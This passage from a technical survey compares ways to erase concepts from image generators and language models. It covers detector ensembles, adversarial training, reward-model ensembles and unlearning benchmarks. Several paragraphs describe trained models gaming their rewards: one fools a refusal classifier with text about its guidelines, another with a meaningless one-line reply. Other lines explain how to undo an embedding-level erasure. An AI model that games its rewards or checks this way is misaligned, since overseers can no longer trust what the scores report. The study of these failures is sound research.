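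Taking the highest value makes false positives more likely, because each added phrase is another chance for a harmless picture to match. If four phrases each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pictures independently, together they would flag 18.5%. The researchers would then need a higher threshold to keep the same specificity, and would lose some of the extra sensitivity.

TILDE's results provide little evidence about the value of a longer descriptor set. George and colleagues describe the four phrases when they define the penalty, but their experiments used only the concept's standard descriptor unless they stated otherwise. The training prompts varied more, but in scene, like the contexts in Diversified Unlearning. GPT-4o-mini wrote 30 per concept, with instructions to use different settings and activities, keep the concept clearly in view and write short, simple sentences.

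### Estimating how many wordings are missing

No one can list every way of asking for a dog, but researchers can estimate how often a particular source would produce a wording they haven't seen. Suppose they ask a language model for one wording 200 separate times, and 30 wordings appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 30/200, or 15%, of further answers would be new.

The reason is simple. Take away any one of the 200 answers and consider whether it would be new to someone who had seen the other 199. It would be new only if its wording occurred once, which is true of 30 of the 200. More formally, if wording $i$ has probability $p_i$ and there are $N$ independent draws, the expected share of wordings that occur once and the expected probability that the next draw is new are

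$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[n_1]}{N}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of wordings that occur exactly once. The two sums differ by only one factor of $1-p_i$, which is close to 1 for rare wordings.

This estimate puts limits on a test result. Suppose the edited model draws the concept for 2% of prompts with the sampled wordings, weighting each wording by how often it turned up. Those wordings make up about 85% of what the source would write, so they contribute 1.7 percentage points. The overall rate is then between 1.7%, if none of the missing wordings bring the concept back, and 16.7%, if all of them do. The 85% estimate is also uncertain. If another 20 wordings had turned up exactly twice, its 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

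The 15% applies only to the source that the researchers sampled. A language model that never produces "the Dark Knight" for Batman could give an estimate near zero, although fans often use the name. The answers must also be independent draws, which a single request for the ten best synonyms doesn't provide. Wei and colleagues used such a request to build the variant list for *EMMA*. To learn about users, researchers would need to sample what users type, and even that would not cover someone who deliberately looks for a wording that works.

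For full descriptions, almost every answer would be a new sentence, so the estimate would approach 100%, and adding more sentences to the list would hardly reduce it. The erasure then has to generalize to descriptions that aren't on the list.

### What wider coverage costs

The wolf in the two-number example lost its features because it shared them with dogs. Wang and colleagues argue that any method that removes a concept robustly, meaning for every possible prompt, will inevitably cause this kind of damage. They record the activations that prompts produce in one cross-attention layer and treat each concept as a region of activation space. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the fraction of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. They estimate $\kappa$ at 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

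Their theorem puts a lower limit on the damage:

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt may still produce the concept. $L$ limits how quickly that probability can change as the activations move, and $\gamma$ bounds the average distance the activations move for prompts about other concepts.

If a prompt reliably produced a horse before erasure, robust erasure must reduce the probability of a horse from about 1 to at most $\varepsilon$. That probability changes by at most $L$ times the distance the activations move, so they must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to donkeys and other neighbours, part of that movement affects them too. This last step needs an assumption about how often prompts for other concepts land in the shared part, which its volume alone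 doesn't determine. The theorem also concerns movement inside the network, which doesn't translate directly into a number of spoiled pictures.

The experiments show a similar trade-off. The table compares results, averaged over the five targets, for STEREO, which changes the model's weights, and SEOT, which works only during generation. The indirect prompts give context without naming the target. For a horse, one such prompt is "a jockey at the racetrack".

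| Method | Target recovered by indirect prompts | Score for preserving neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SEOT | 24.5 | 85.1 |

STEREO's preservation score was 32.0 for the neighbours of "castle" but 1.8 for those of "dog". None of the 13 methods, including three designed to protect other concepts, combined strong erasure with strong preservation.

Some of this damage depends on which concepts count as neighbours. Wang and colleagues want a model that has unlearned "dog" to keep puppies and labradors, and one that has unlearned "horse" to keep mares and foals. But mares and ponies are horses, so a developer who wanted to remove all horses would count losing them as success. The overlap between "horse" and "mare" alone gives a coefficient of 0.78, adding "pony" raises it to 0.81, and the other five neighbours add nothing. The coefficient therefore doesn't show how much horses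 overlap with other animals. Some of the damage is still unwanted, because STEREO also visibly degraded donkeys and zebras after erasing horses.

Adding "jockey" to a list of wordings for "horse" would also have a drawback. Although a jockey is not a kind of horse, a model that could draw racing jockeys but never their horses would have lost something useful.

Fan and colleagues found that adding synonyms hardly affected general picture quality, which is compatible with this trade-off. They measured quality on 10,000 everyday captions, where damage to a few closely related concepts would barely change the average. A test of whether wider coverage causes such damage has to measure those concepts separately.

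### Choosing a replacement

Anyone who erases a concept by redirecting it to an anchor also has to decide which words count as synonyms. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using 25 kinds of object in five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They generated 500 pictures of each kind and checked whether the right label was among an image classifier's top five predictions. In each group, they erased one concept with seven different anchors.

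| Anchor | Effect |
|---|---|
| A synonym | Other concepts changed least, but erasure was least effective |
| A closely related concept that is not a synonym | The best choices preserved other concepts best while still erasing the target |
| An unrelated concept | About the same damage to other concepts as an empty prompt |

The other anchors were a broader category, such as "dog" for the English springer, and an empty prompt. A synonym fails as an anchor because training then changes almost nothing. If the anchor for "garbage truck" is "waste collection vehicle", the model still learns to draw a garbage truck. Redirecting "garbage truck" to "moving van" removes the garbage truck but keeps the general shape of a large vehicle, so the model's images of other vehicles are degraded less. For English springers, a good anchor was another breed, the Clumber spaniel.

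The damage was mostly local with every anchor tested. Erasing English springers reduced the model's ability to draw similar dogs but had little effect on most other objects. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells). The original model drew these correctly only about 60% of the time, and erasing almost anything made it worse at drawing them. A retention test limited to things the model draws well would not detect this damage.

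Bui and colleagues' method, AGE, searches at each training step for the anchor that gives the largest loss, then changes the weights to reduce that loss. One part of the loss compares the edited model's response to the target with the original model's response to the anchor. This part is small for synonyms, so the search avoids them. Another part measures how much the edit has disturbed the anchor, which favours the target's close neighbours because the edit disturbs them most. The choice of anchor depends on the balance between the two parts, since the first could also be large for a completely unrelated anchor.

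Automatic selection does not always protect neighbours. In the test with ten celebrities, AGE was the worst of the five methods at preserving other celebrities, with or without varied sentences. Erasing ten people at once is harder than erasing one breed of dog, since each edit can disturb the faces that the other edits rely on.

The choice of anchor also depends on how much the developer wants to erase. A Clumber spaniel is a reasonable replacement for an English springer, but it wouldn't work for "dog", because the model would still draw dogs. For "dog", a wolf or a fox would be closer to what Bui and colleagues recommend.

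## Combining several detectors

Using several detectors might help when the model draws the concept but one detector fails to recognise it, a problem that testing more wordings doesn't solve. Researchers can train a network against several adversaries, use several detectors to steer each picture while the model generates it, or run several detectors on the finished pictures. At all three stages, the benefit depends on how often the detectors miss the same pictures.

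### Rules for combining detectors

Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of the pictures that show a concept and wrongly flag 2% of those that don't. If their errors are independent, the combined error rates depend on how many detectors must flag a picture before it counts as showing the concept.

| A picture counts as showing the concept if | Concept missed | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
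| Any detector flags it | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | Under 0.001% |

A program can combine the detectors' scores instead of their verdicts. If three detectors give a picture scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would not flag the picture. Under the worst-case rule, the program uses the highest score, 0.9, and flags it. If all the detectors have the same threshold, this rule gives the same verdicts as flagging a picture whenever at least one detector flags it. Both ways of combining scores require the scores to be on the same scale, because 0.30 is a high CLIP similarity but a low probability.

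The best rule depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose an erased model still draws the concept in 1% of pictures. Counting any flag would mark about 6.8% of its pictures, mostly false alarms. The majority rule would mark 1.1%, much closer to the true rate. But the majority rule misses a picture if only one of the three detectors recognises an unusual form of the concept in it, so counting any flag is better for finding residuals, as long as people then check the flagged pictures.

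### When detectors miss the same pictures

Two detectors that each miss 10% of the concept's pictures will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent. In general, the rate at which both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. A picture that gets past one detector then has a 55% chance of getting past the other.

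False alarms are easier to limit. If two detectors each wrongly flag 2% of harmless pictures, together they flag at most 4%, however correlated their errors are. Adding a detector therefore raises the false alarm rate by no more than that detector's own rate, but the benefit could be close to zero.

Misses can be correlated even if the detectors have nothing in common, because some pictures are hard for every detector. Suppose 90% of a concept's pictures are typical and each detector misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are unusual and each detector misses 82% of those. Each detector then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, two detectors will both miss the same 6.8% of all the pictures, a correlation of 0.64. If an erasure then removes the typical pictures and leaves the unusual ones, the pair misses 67% of what remains, rather than the 6.8% a researcher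 would expect after testing it only on the original model.

A shared encoder makes this worse, even if the detectors apply different rules. A classifier built on CLIP receives only CLIP's embedding of the picture, so if an odd-looking Pikachu's embedding lies among those of ordinary mice, the two will be hard to separate with any classifier that uses these embeddings. According to Qu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's safety filter compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 20 sensitive concepts and blocks the picture if it is too close to any of them. Q16 also starts from a CLIP embedding, but compares it with two text embeddings that its developers adjusted to fit labelled images.

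Shared training data can have a similar effect. If two detectors were trained to detect nudity only on photographs, both may miss it in paintings, even if their encoders are different. Their separate error rates don't reveal this overlap, so researchers need to run both detectors on the same labelled pictures, ideally ones from the edited model, and count those that both miss.

### Q16 and NudeNet together

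The best-known combination in image safety is Q16 with NudeNet. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), which introduced a method for steering Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content, used Q16 to detect inappropriate images in general and NudeNet to detect sexually explicit ones. An image counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. Gandikota and colleagues used the same rule to test ESD on categories such as violence and hate.

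Q16 and NudeNet mostly cover different content, so one often won't catch what the other misses. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) found that Q16 did worse than random guessing on a dataset of explicit images. If that also holds for images from an erased model, the pair depends almost entirely on NudeNet to find nudity. It depends on Q16 to find violence, because NudeNet detects only body parts.

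*Safe Latent Diffusion* and *SHIFT* (2026) combine this pair of classifiers in the same way, but their rates are not comparable because they count different NudeNet detections. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counted only exposed genitalia. *SHIFT* counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of someone barefoot on a beach could count as inappropriate.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, apply the any-flag rule twice. They generate ten images per prompt and count an image as unsafe if Q16 or NudeNet flags it. They report the share of images that are unsafe and the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image. The table shows their results on Flux for their own method, SafeDIG, and an earlier one, SAeUron, both of which use sparse autoencoders to change the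 model's activations.

| Method | Images flagged | Prompts with at least one flagged image |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| SAeUron | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| SafeDIG | 11.5% | 38.0% |

SAeUron reduced the share of flagged images but increased the share of prompts that produced one, so whether it helped depends on the measure. Images from the same prompt also tend to get the same result. If every image from the unprotected model had an independent 24.7% chance of being flagged, about 94% of prompts would have produced at least one flagged image, instead of 54%. Counting prompts also multiplies false alarms, because one wrongly flagged image is enough for a prompt to count. Counting proposals had the same effect in the tests of STACE.

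NudeNet and Q16 don't check whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) report in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that both classifiers frequently label meaningless noise from a collapsed model as safe. Adding a third nudity detector wouldn't reveal the problem, because the noise contains no nudity. Kil and colleagues instead use a vision-language model to sort pictures into four groups: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, and not relevant to the prompt. The last group distinguishes a collapsed model from successful erasure.

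### Several adversaries during training

Elazar and Goldberg, whose post-hoc classifiers recovered demographic information that a single adversary had missed, also tried using several adversaries at once. They hoped that each would focus on a different aspect of the representation. With $k$ adversaries, training minimises

$$L_y\big(c(h(x)),y\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_z\big(\mathrm{adv}_j(g_\lambda(h(x))),z\big)$$

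Here $h(x)$ is the encoder's representation of a tweet, $c$ predicts the main label $y$, and each adversary predicts the hidden attribute $z$. The function $g_\lambda$ passes the representation on unchanged but reverses the training signal sent back to the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the adversaries' predictions fail, as it does with a single adversary. The adversaries differ only in their random starting weights.

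The table shows how often a post-hoc classifier recovered the attribute, and chance is again 50%. For the last column, race and sentiment were correlated in the encoder's training data.

| Adversaries | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) | Race, correlated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% | 70.8% |
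| 3 | 56.5% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% | 58.6% |

Training with five adversaries gave the lowest recovery in every column, but two adversaries gave higher recovery than one in three of the four columns. Some of the differences are small. The test set for race had 10,000 tweets, so sampling alone gives each figure in the first column a margin of error of about one percentage point. Results can also vary between training runs.

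Adding adversaries also made training less stable. With five adversaries, accuracy on the main task in the race experiment stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data. With ten, the network could not learn the task at all. This may be because the formula adds up the adversaries' losses, so each new adversary increases the total pressure on the encoder.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, divide the sum by the number of adversaries, which keeps the total pressure about the same. They also found that adversaries with different starting weights still tend to learn similar representations, so they added a penalty for similarity:

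$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}=\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\ne j}\big\lVert h_{A_i}^{\top}h_{A_j}\big\rVert_F^2$$

$h_{A_i}$ is the representation that adversary $i$ computes from the encoder's output just before making its prediction. The penalty is zero when every pair of these representations is orthogonal, meaning that their features don't overlap.

The experiment used tweets, with sentiment as the main task and race, inferred from dialect, as the attribute to hide. In the training data, 80% of the tweets from one group were happy and 80% from the other were sad. The test data were balanced. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups in how often the model recognised positive-class tweets. All figures are averages over ten runs.

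| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Gap between groups | Race recovered from representation | Race recovered from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Adversaries forced to differ | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Forcing the adversaries to differ made the model's predictions fairer than using three adversaries without that constraint, but it left most of the information about race in the representation. A linear classifier could still recover race about 85% of the time, almost as often as without any adversary. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the pretrained encoder, which they kept fixed while training only the layers above it.

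### Steering with several detectors

Methods that steer generation usually combine detectors for different concepts. *CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) trains a small classifier to recognise a concept in a prompt's embedding, using 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without the concept. If the classifier gives a new prompt a probability above 0.5, the program adjusts the embedding step by step to lower that probability, then passes the adjusted embedding to the image generator, whose weights don't change.

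Nguyen and Patel erase several concepts by training one classifier for each and combining the classifiers' adjustments. They tested this on Flux with 100 prompts that each contained nudity, Van Gogh's style and a church. Detection rates fell from 77% to 15% for nudity, from 86% to 7% for the style, and from 45% to 14% for churches. But if the Van Gogh classifier fails to recognise "Starry Night", the other two don't provide backup, because they were never trained to find his style.

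Using more classifiers also produces more false alarms. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the nudity classifier wrongly flagged 7.2% of 30,000 ordinary captions. Nguyen and Patel also trained 100 classifiers for 100 artists. If each independently and wrongly flagged 1% of other prompts, 63% of those prompts would trigger at least one classifier. A false alarm does limited damage because the resulting adjustment is usually small. With all the classifiers in use, the average CLIP score for the artists the model was supposed to keep fell from 28.9 to 27.9, compared with 28.6 for MACE and 25.7 for UCE.

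Kil and colleagues use two detectors for the same concept. While the model generates a picture, one detector checks for regions that match phrases such as "naked body", and the other checks for regions that match example images. The program uses the higher of the two detectors' values at each point, which is the worst-case rule. The example images are meant to help with metaphors, such as "a dark exchange in an alley" for a drug deal.

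But neither detector has any effect until a separate test has found the concept. That test compares the change the prompt makes to the noise estimate with the change that words for the unsafe concept would make. If the test misses 10% of unsafe pictures, the overall miss rate is at least 10%, however good the two detectors are. The detectors also aren't fully independent, since both rely on CLIP embeddings and the same cross-attention layers.

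DoCo, the reward method and TILDE each train a generator against a single detector. George and colleagues suggest that TILDE could use an ensemble of judge models for ambiguous or complex concepts, but they don't test it. Averaging the judges' scores before calculating the penalty could hide a strong detection by one judge, just as averaging over varied descriptors can. Calculating a penalty for each judge and adding the penalties would avoid this.

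A second detector could substantially reduce the share of undetected pictures. In the earlier example of ideal erasure, removing the detected pictures raised the undetected share from 2% to 20%. If a second detector caught half of the pictures the first one missed, the undetected share would be 11%.

### Optimising against the whole set

The best evidence on training against several detectors comes from language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so that the predicted rating rises while the real quality of its answers falls. An ensemble of reward models should make this harder, because an answer has to exploit errors in several of them at once.

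Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and optimised answers against ensembles of smaller ones. They tried the worst-case rule, which here means using the lowest reward in the ensemble, and a rule that lowers the reward when the ensemble disagrees. When they selected the best of many answers, these rules almost eliminated overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning the rules reduced it, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original model prevented it.

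Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble sometimes made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. By analogy, several classifiers built on one copy of CLIP would probably protect an image generator less well than detectors with separately trained encoders.

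After a model has trained against a set of detectors, their failure to find the concept is weak evidence that it is gone. Any pictures of the concept that the model still produces are likely to be ones that all of these detectors miss. This is the main reason to keep one detector out of training, even though including it could have made the set stronger.

The earlier example with typical and unusual pictures shows the drawback of this. Two detectors together missed 6.8% of pictures of the concept, and a third detector of the same quality would reduce that to 5.5%. Suppose the original model always draws the concept in response to a prompt, and training against two detectors makes the model draw something harmless in place of every picture that either one flags. The concept remains in 6.8% of the model's pictures, but the two training detectors flag none of them. A third detector held out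 of training would flag about 1.2% of the model's pictures, ignoring false alarms. That is far below the true rate of 6.8%, but it would reveal a problem that the other two could not detect.

A held-out detector is most useful when it differs from the training detectors in both its encoder and its training data. *Prompt-Noise Optimization* trained a single classifier on two datasets instead of combining several classifiers, and it was more accurate than Q16 on both. But the paper used the same classifier to guide generation and to score the results, so the scores can't show whether the method had learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

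CGCE's check is better because its classifier receives only the prompt, while NudeNet and the judge model GPT-4o mini examine the pictures. The next table shows the share of pictures that each of these two detectors flagged for the Ring-A-Bell adversarial prompts. SLD-Max is the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, and SAFREE removes unsafe directions from the prompt's embedding.

| Method | NudeNet | GPT-4o mini |
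|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 64.2% | 38.3% |
| SAFREE | 74.7% | 87.7% |
| CGCE | 3.9% | 2.1% |

The two detectors disagree considerably about the older methods. If they examined the same pictures, only NudeNet flagged at least 26% of SLD-Max's pictures, and only GPT-4o mini flagged at least 13% of SAFREE's. For CGCE, at least one detector would have flagged between 3.9% and 6.0% of the pictures. The exact figure depends on how much the flags overlap, which is unknown because Nguyen and Patel report only each detector's total.

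A detector can lose its independence even if it isn't used in training. If researchers try many settings and keep the one that the held-out detector rates best, they may select a model that still produces pictures of the concept that the detector happens to miss. George and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and kept the smallest that gave a stable rate of forgetting. If they measured that rate with their judge model, the judge helped select the model it later evaluated. Choosing among four settings probably has little effect, but a search over hundreds would need another detector, or people, for the final check.

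## The same gap in language models

In a language model, a developer wants to remove a body of knowledge, not a style or shape that can be looked for. For Van Gogh, that knowledge could include his birthplace, his paintings and his brother Theo. No single answer contains all of it, and the model can reveal any part in new wording.

The detectors for language models are also different. A word-list detector searches an answer for the concept's name and related terms. A refusal detector estimates whether the model declined to answer. A question set compares the model's answers with known ones, and a judge model checks whether an answer reveals facts about the concept. Most of these can also serve as rewards in training, like the classifier scores used to train image generators.

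### Four rewards for forgetting

Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to forget ten people, including Van Gogh, Karl Marx and Bruce Lee. They wanted a model asked about Bruce Lee's fighting style to say something useful about martial arts without revealing facts about him, rather than refuse to answer.

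For each question, the model writes eight answers, and the program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)+0.0001}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The study compared four rewards.

| Reward | How the program scores an answer |
|---|---|
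| Forbidden words | 1 if the answer contains none of the listed terms, otherwise 0 |
| Penalised refusals | 0 if it contains a listed term; otherwise 0.4, plus up to 0.6 if a classifier is confident that it isn't a refusal |
| Judge's rubric | 1 for a useful answer on the broader topic that reveals nothing about the person, less for other answers, and 0 for refusals |
| Rewarded refusals | The classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal |

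Balbastre and colleagues then asked each model 60 unused questions per person, and a different judge model labelled the answers. They also ran RWKU, a benchmark that measures how closely a model's answers match the expected facts. The table shows medians over the ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model. A larger drop in the RWKU score means more forgetting.

| Reward | Names the person | Reveals facts | Useful on the broader topic | Refuses or avoids the topic | Change in RWKU score |
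|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | 23.3% | 32.5% | 60.0% | 73.3% | −0.316 |
| Penalised refusals | 21.7% | 45.0% | 95.0% | 32.5% | −0.217 |
| Judge's rubric | 2.5% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% | −0.218 |
| Rewarded refusals | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 100% | −0.261 |

According to RWKU, the forbidden-word reward worked best, and the rubric did no better than penalising refusals. The judge's labels give a very different picture, with facts in 1.7% of answers after training with the rubric and 45% after training with penalised refusals. (An answer can be useful and also count as avoiding the topic, because it discusses something broader than the question.)

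The results of the two tests differ even more for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding refusals left facts in 6.7% of answers but lowered the RWKU score by only 0.036. Penalising them left facts in 36.7% of answers and lowered the score by 0.194, the largest drop for any reward. Balbastre and colleagues conclude that an RWKU score doesn't show which behaviour produced it. But their own questions come from the same source as the training questions, while RWKU also uses other kinds, including adversarial ones. A model that learned to refuse only familiar kinds of question would do well on their test and badly on RWKU, and the RWKU result would then be the correct one.

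### Answers that drop the name and keep the facts

The judge labelled names and facts separately, so it could record an answer that revealed facts about Van Gogh without naming him. Such an answer is like a picture in his style that an image detector misses. After training that penalised refusals, the 3-billion-parameter model named the person in a median of 21.7% of answers and revealed facts in a median of 45%. If both medians described the same person, at least 23% of the answers would contain facts without the name. The two medians may describe different people, though, and the study doesn't count such answers directly.

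A word list also flags answers that reveal almost nothing. After the 7-billion-parameter model had learned to refuse, 40.8% of its answers still named the person, but only 6.7% contained facts. A list containing Marlon Brando's name, for example, would flag "I can't discuss Marlon Brando."

Under the forbidden-word reward, the two smallest models refused or avoided the topic in at least about 98% of answers, since refusing is an easy way to leave out the listed words. The largest model gave useful answers on the broader topic but revealed facts in half of them.

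Some models found ways to satisfy the refusal classifier. One model that lost reward for refusing responded to a question about Karl Marx with three paragraphs about its guidelines and its role as an assistant, which the classifier didn't count as a refusal. Another, rewarded for refusing, answered a long question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative," which the classifier counted as a refusal.

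The rubric produced the best answers, but the comparison favours it. If all eight answers to a question get the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When training with the rubric started from the original models, it made progress for only five of the ten people at the smallest size and for none at the largest. Balbastre and colleagues therefore first trained every model in the table on sample answers that moved to a neighbouring topic, which is close to what the rubric rewards. The comparison also relies on two GPT models, one for the reward and another for the final labels. They may miss the same leaks, a problem that reward-model ensembles can have too.

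### Recognising an answer and writing one

A question set checks facts directly, but the result depends on the answer format. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested 18 concepts, from Harry Potter to uranium, and asked every question in two formats. The model chose from four options in one format, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and wrote its own answer for a judge model to mark in the other.

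The experiments tested several existing erasure methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One, RMU, trains a model so that text about the concept produces random activations. Another, CRISP, suppresses internal features that respond to such text.

| Model | Method | Correct, multiple choice | Correct, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | No erasure | 73.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemma | RMU | 43.4% | 7.3% |
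| Gemma | CRISP | 32.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama | No erasure | 84.4% | 67.1% |
| Llama | RMU | 22.8% | 4.2% |
| Llama | CRISP | 36.9% | 4.8% |

Written and multiple-choice results differed most for PISCES, a method designed to stop a model from writing about a concept. On eight of the concepts, with settings chosen for written answers, erasure lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 74.5% to 11.0% on written answers, but only from 86.2% to 76.0% on multiple-choice questions.

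Guessing explains little of this gap. If a model can identify the correct answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random among four options for the rest, its multiple-choice accuracy is $k+(1-k)/4$. On that assumption, the model could identify 82% of the answers before erasure and 68% afterwards, so it could still identify most of what it no longer wrote.

A low score on written answers can also come from general damage to the model. After CRISP, Gemma's written accuracy on neighbouring topics fell from 81.9% to 41.9%, so some of its failures on the erased concept may come from a reduced ability to answer similar questions.

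The test format also affects the erasure, because developers use test results to choose a method's settings. Settings that Suslik and colleagues chose with multiple-choice questions also gave low scores on written answers. For most methods, however, settings chosen with written answers did not give low scores on multiple-choice questions. On the eight concepts, CRISP's multiple-choice score on Llama was 38.3% with settings chosen for multiple-choice questions and 61.0% with settings chosen for written answers.

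### Editing the embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one in a table. RMU, CRISP and PISCES all work on the layers after this table. After they erase Harry Potter, "Hogwarts" still has its original embedding, which shares features with those of "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort". Suslik and colleagues suspected that these shared features make the concept easier to relearn, and designed EMBER to remove them.

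EMBER collects the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It breaks their embeddings down into a few hundred directions or fewer, each used by about 1% of the tokens, and keeps those that occur mainly in the concept's own vocabulary and that a language model confirms are about the concept. It then subtracts them from the embedding $e_t$ of each affected token:

$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

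Here $F$ is the set of directions to remove, $z_i$ is one of them, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it the token contains, and $\delta$ is the strength. The rest of the embedding stays the same. Gemma could still describe Prince Harry after an erasure of Harry Potter that included EMBER. For each concept, EMBER changed at most 86 tokens in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

Adding EMBER to CRISP on Gemma lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the erased concept from 32.9% to 29.2% but raised accuracy on written answers from 2.1% to 10.1%, so whether it helped depends on the question format. Written accuracy on neighbouring topics rose from 41.9% to 69.1%. Adding EMBER therefore did much less damage to related knowledge, which may also be why the model could answer more written questions about the erased concept.

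On its own, EMBER reduced Llama's multiple-choice accuracy to 45.8%. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding, which removes everything specific to each token, reduced it only to 69.6%, so lost information probably doesn't explain all of EMBER's effect. An edit strength of 1 removes exactly the component the method found, but Suslik and colleagues tried strengths up to 200, and erasure kept improving quickly up to about 50. A strength of 50 pushes the embedding far in the opposite direction.

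### What a little retraining restores

In a relearning test, researchers briefly retrain the model on related text after erasure and measure how much knowledge returns. Suslik and colleagues used two passes over paragraphs about the concept, leaving out any that directly answered the test questions. The table shows Llama's multiple-choice accuracy, which was 84.4% before erasure. SNMF, a method of their own, edits the later layers in a similar way to EMBER.

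| Method | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

Retraining on paragraphs that didn't contain the answers brought the RMU model most of the way back to its original score. Before retraining, it scored 22.8%, which suggested complete erasure because guessing gives 25%. EMBER made no difference to RMU's score before retraining but a large difference afterwards, so testing with the question set alone would have missed its effect.

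Some of the recovered accuracy comes from the retraining itself. Related text can make some questions easier even for a model that never learned the concept, and the study has no such model for comparison. But the same kind of retraining brought SNMF with EMBER only to 35%, so the text can't explain RMU's whole recovery unless EMBER's strong edits make the concept harder to relearn. In that case, EMBER's low figures would overstate how much knowledge it removed.

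Suslik and colleagues also acknowledge two ways around the edit. It covers only English tokens, so the concept may remain accessible in other languages. Gemma originally uses the same table for input and output tokens, but EMBER changes only the input copy, so someone with the weights could undo the edit by replacing that copy with the intact output table.

### A guarantee against confidence tests

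A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on, so a detector can use the model's confidence to judge whether a passage was in the training data. *Forgetting-MarI* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) claims that after its procedure "any confidence-based test" should fail to separate forgotten text from text the model never saw.

Their method tries to remove only what the forgotten text adds to the text the model may keep. At each position $t$, it compares the model's average next-word probabilities on the retained text, $p_t^r$, with those on the retained and forgotten text together, $p_t^d$. Training reduces the difference:

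$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{JSD}(p_t^d,p_t^r)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical. It reflects how well the best possible discriminator could tell them apart, and the program calculates it without training an adversary.

The main theorem concerns a forgotten passage $u$ and a retained passage $r$. Let $S(u,u)$ be the model's average surprise at the words of $u$ when it reads them in order, and $S(u,r)$ its surprise at the same words when the preceding text comes from $r$ instead. Then

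$$|S(u,u)-S(u,r)|\le\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\gamma(1-\alpha)}\sqrt{I}$$

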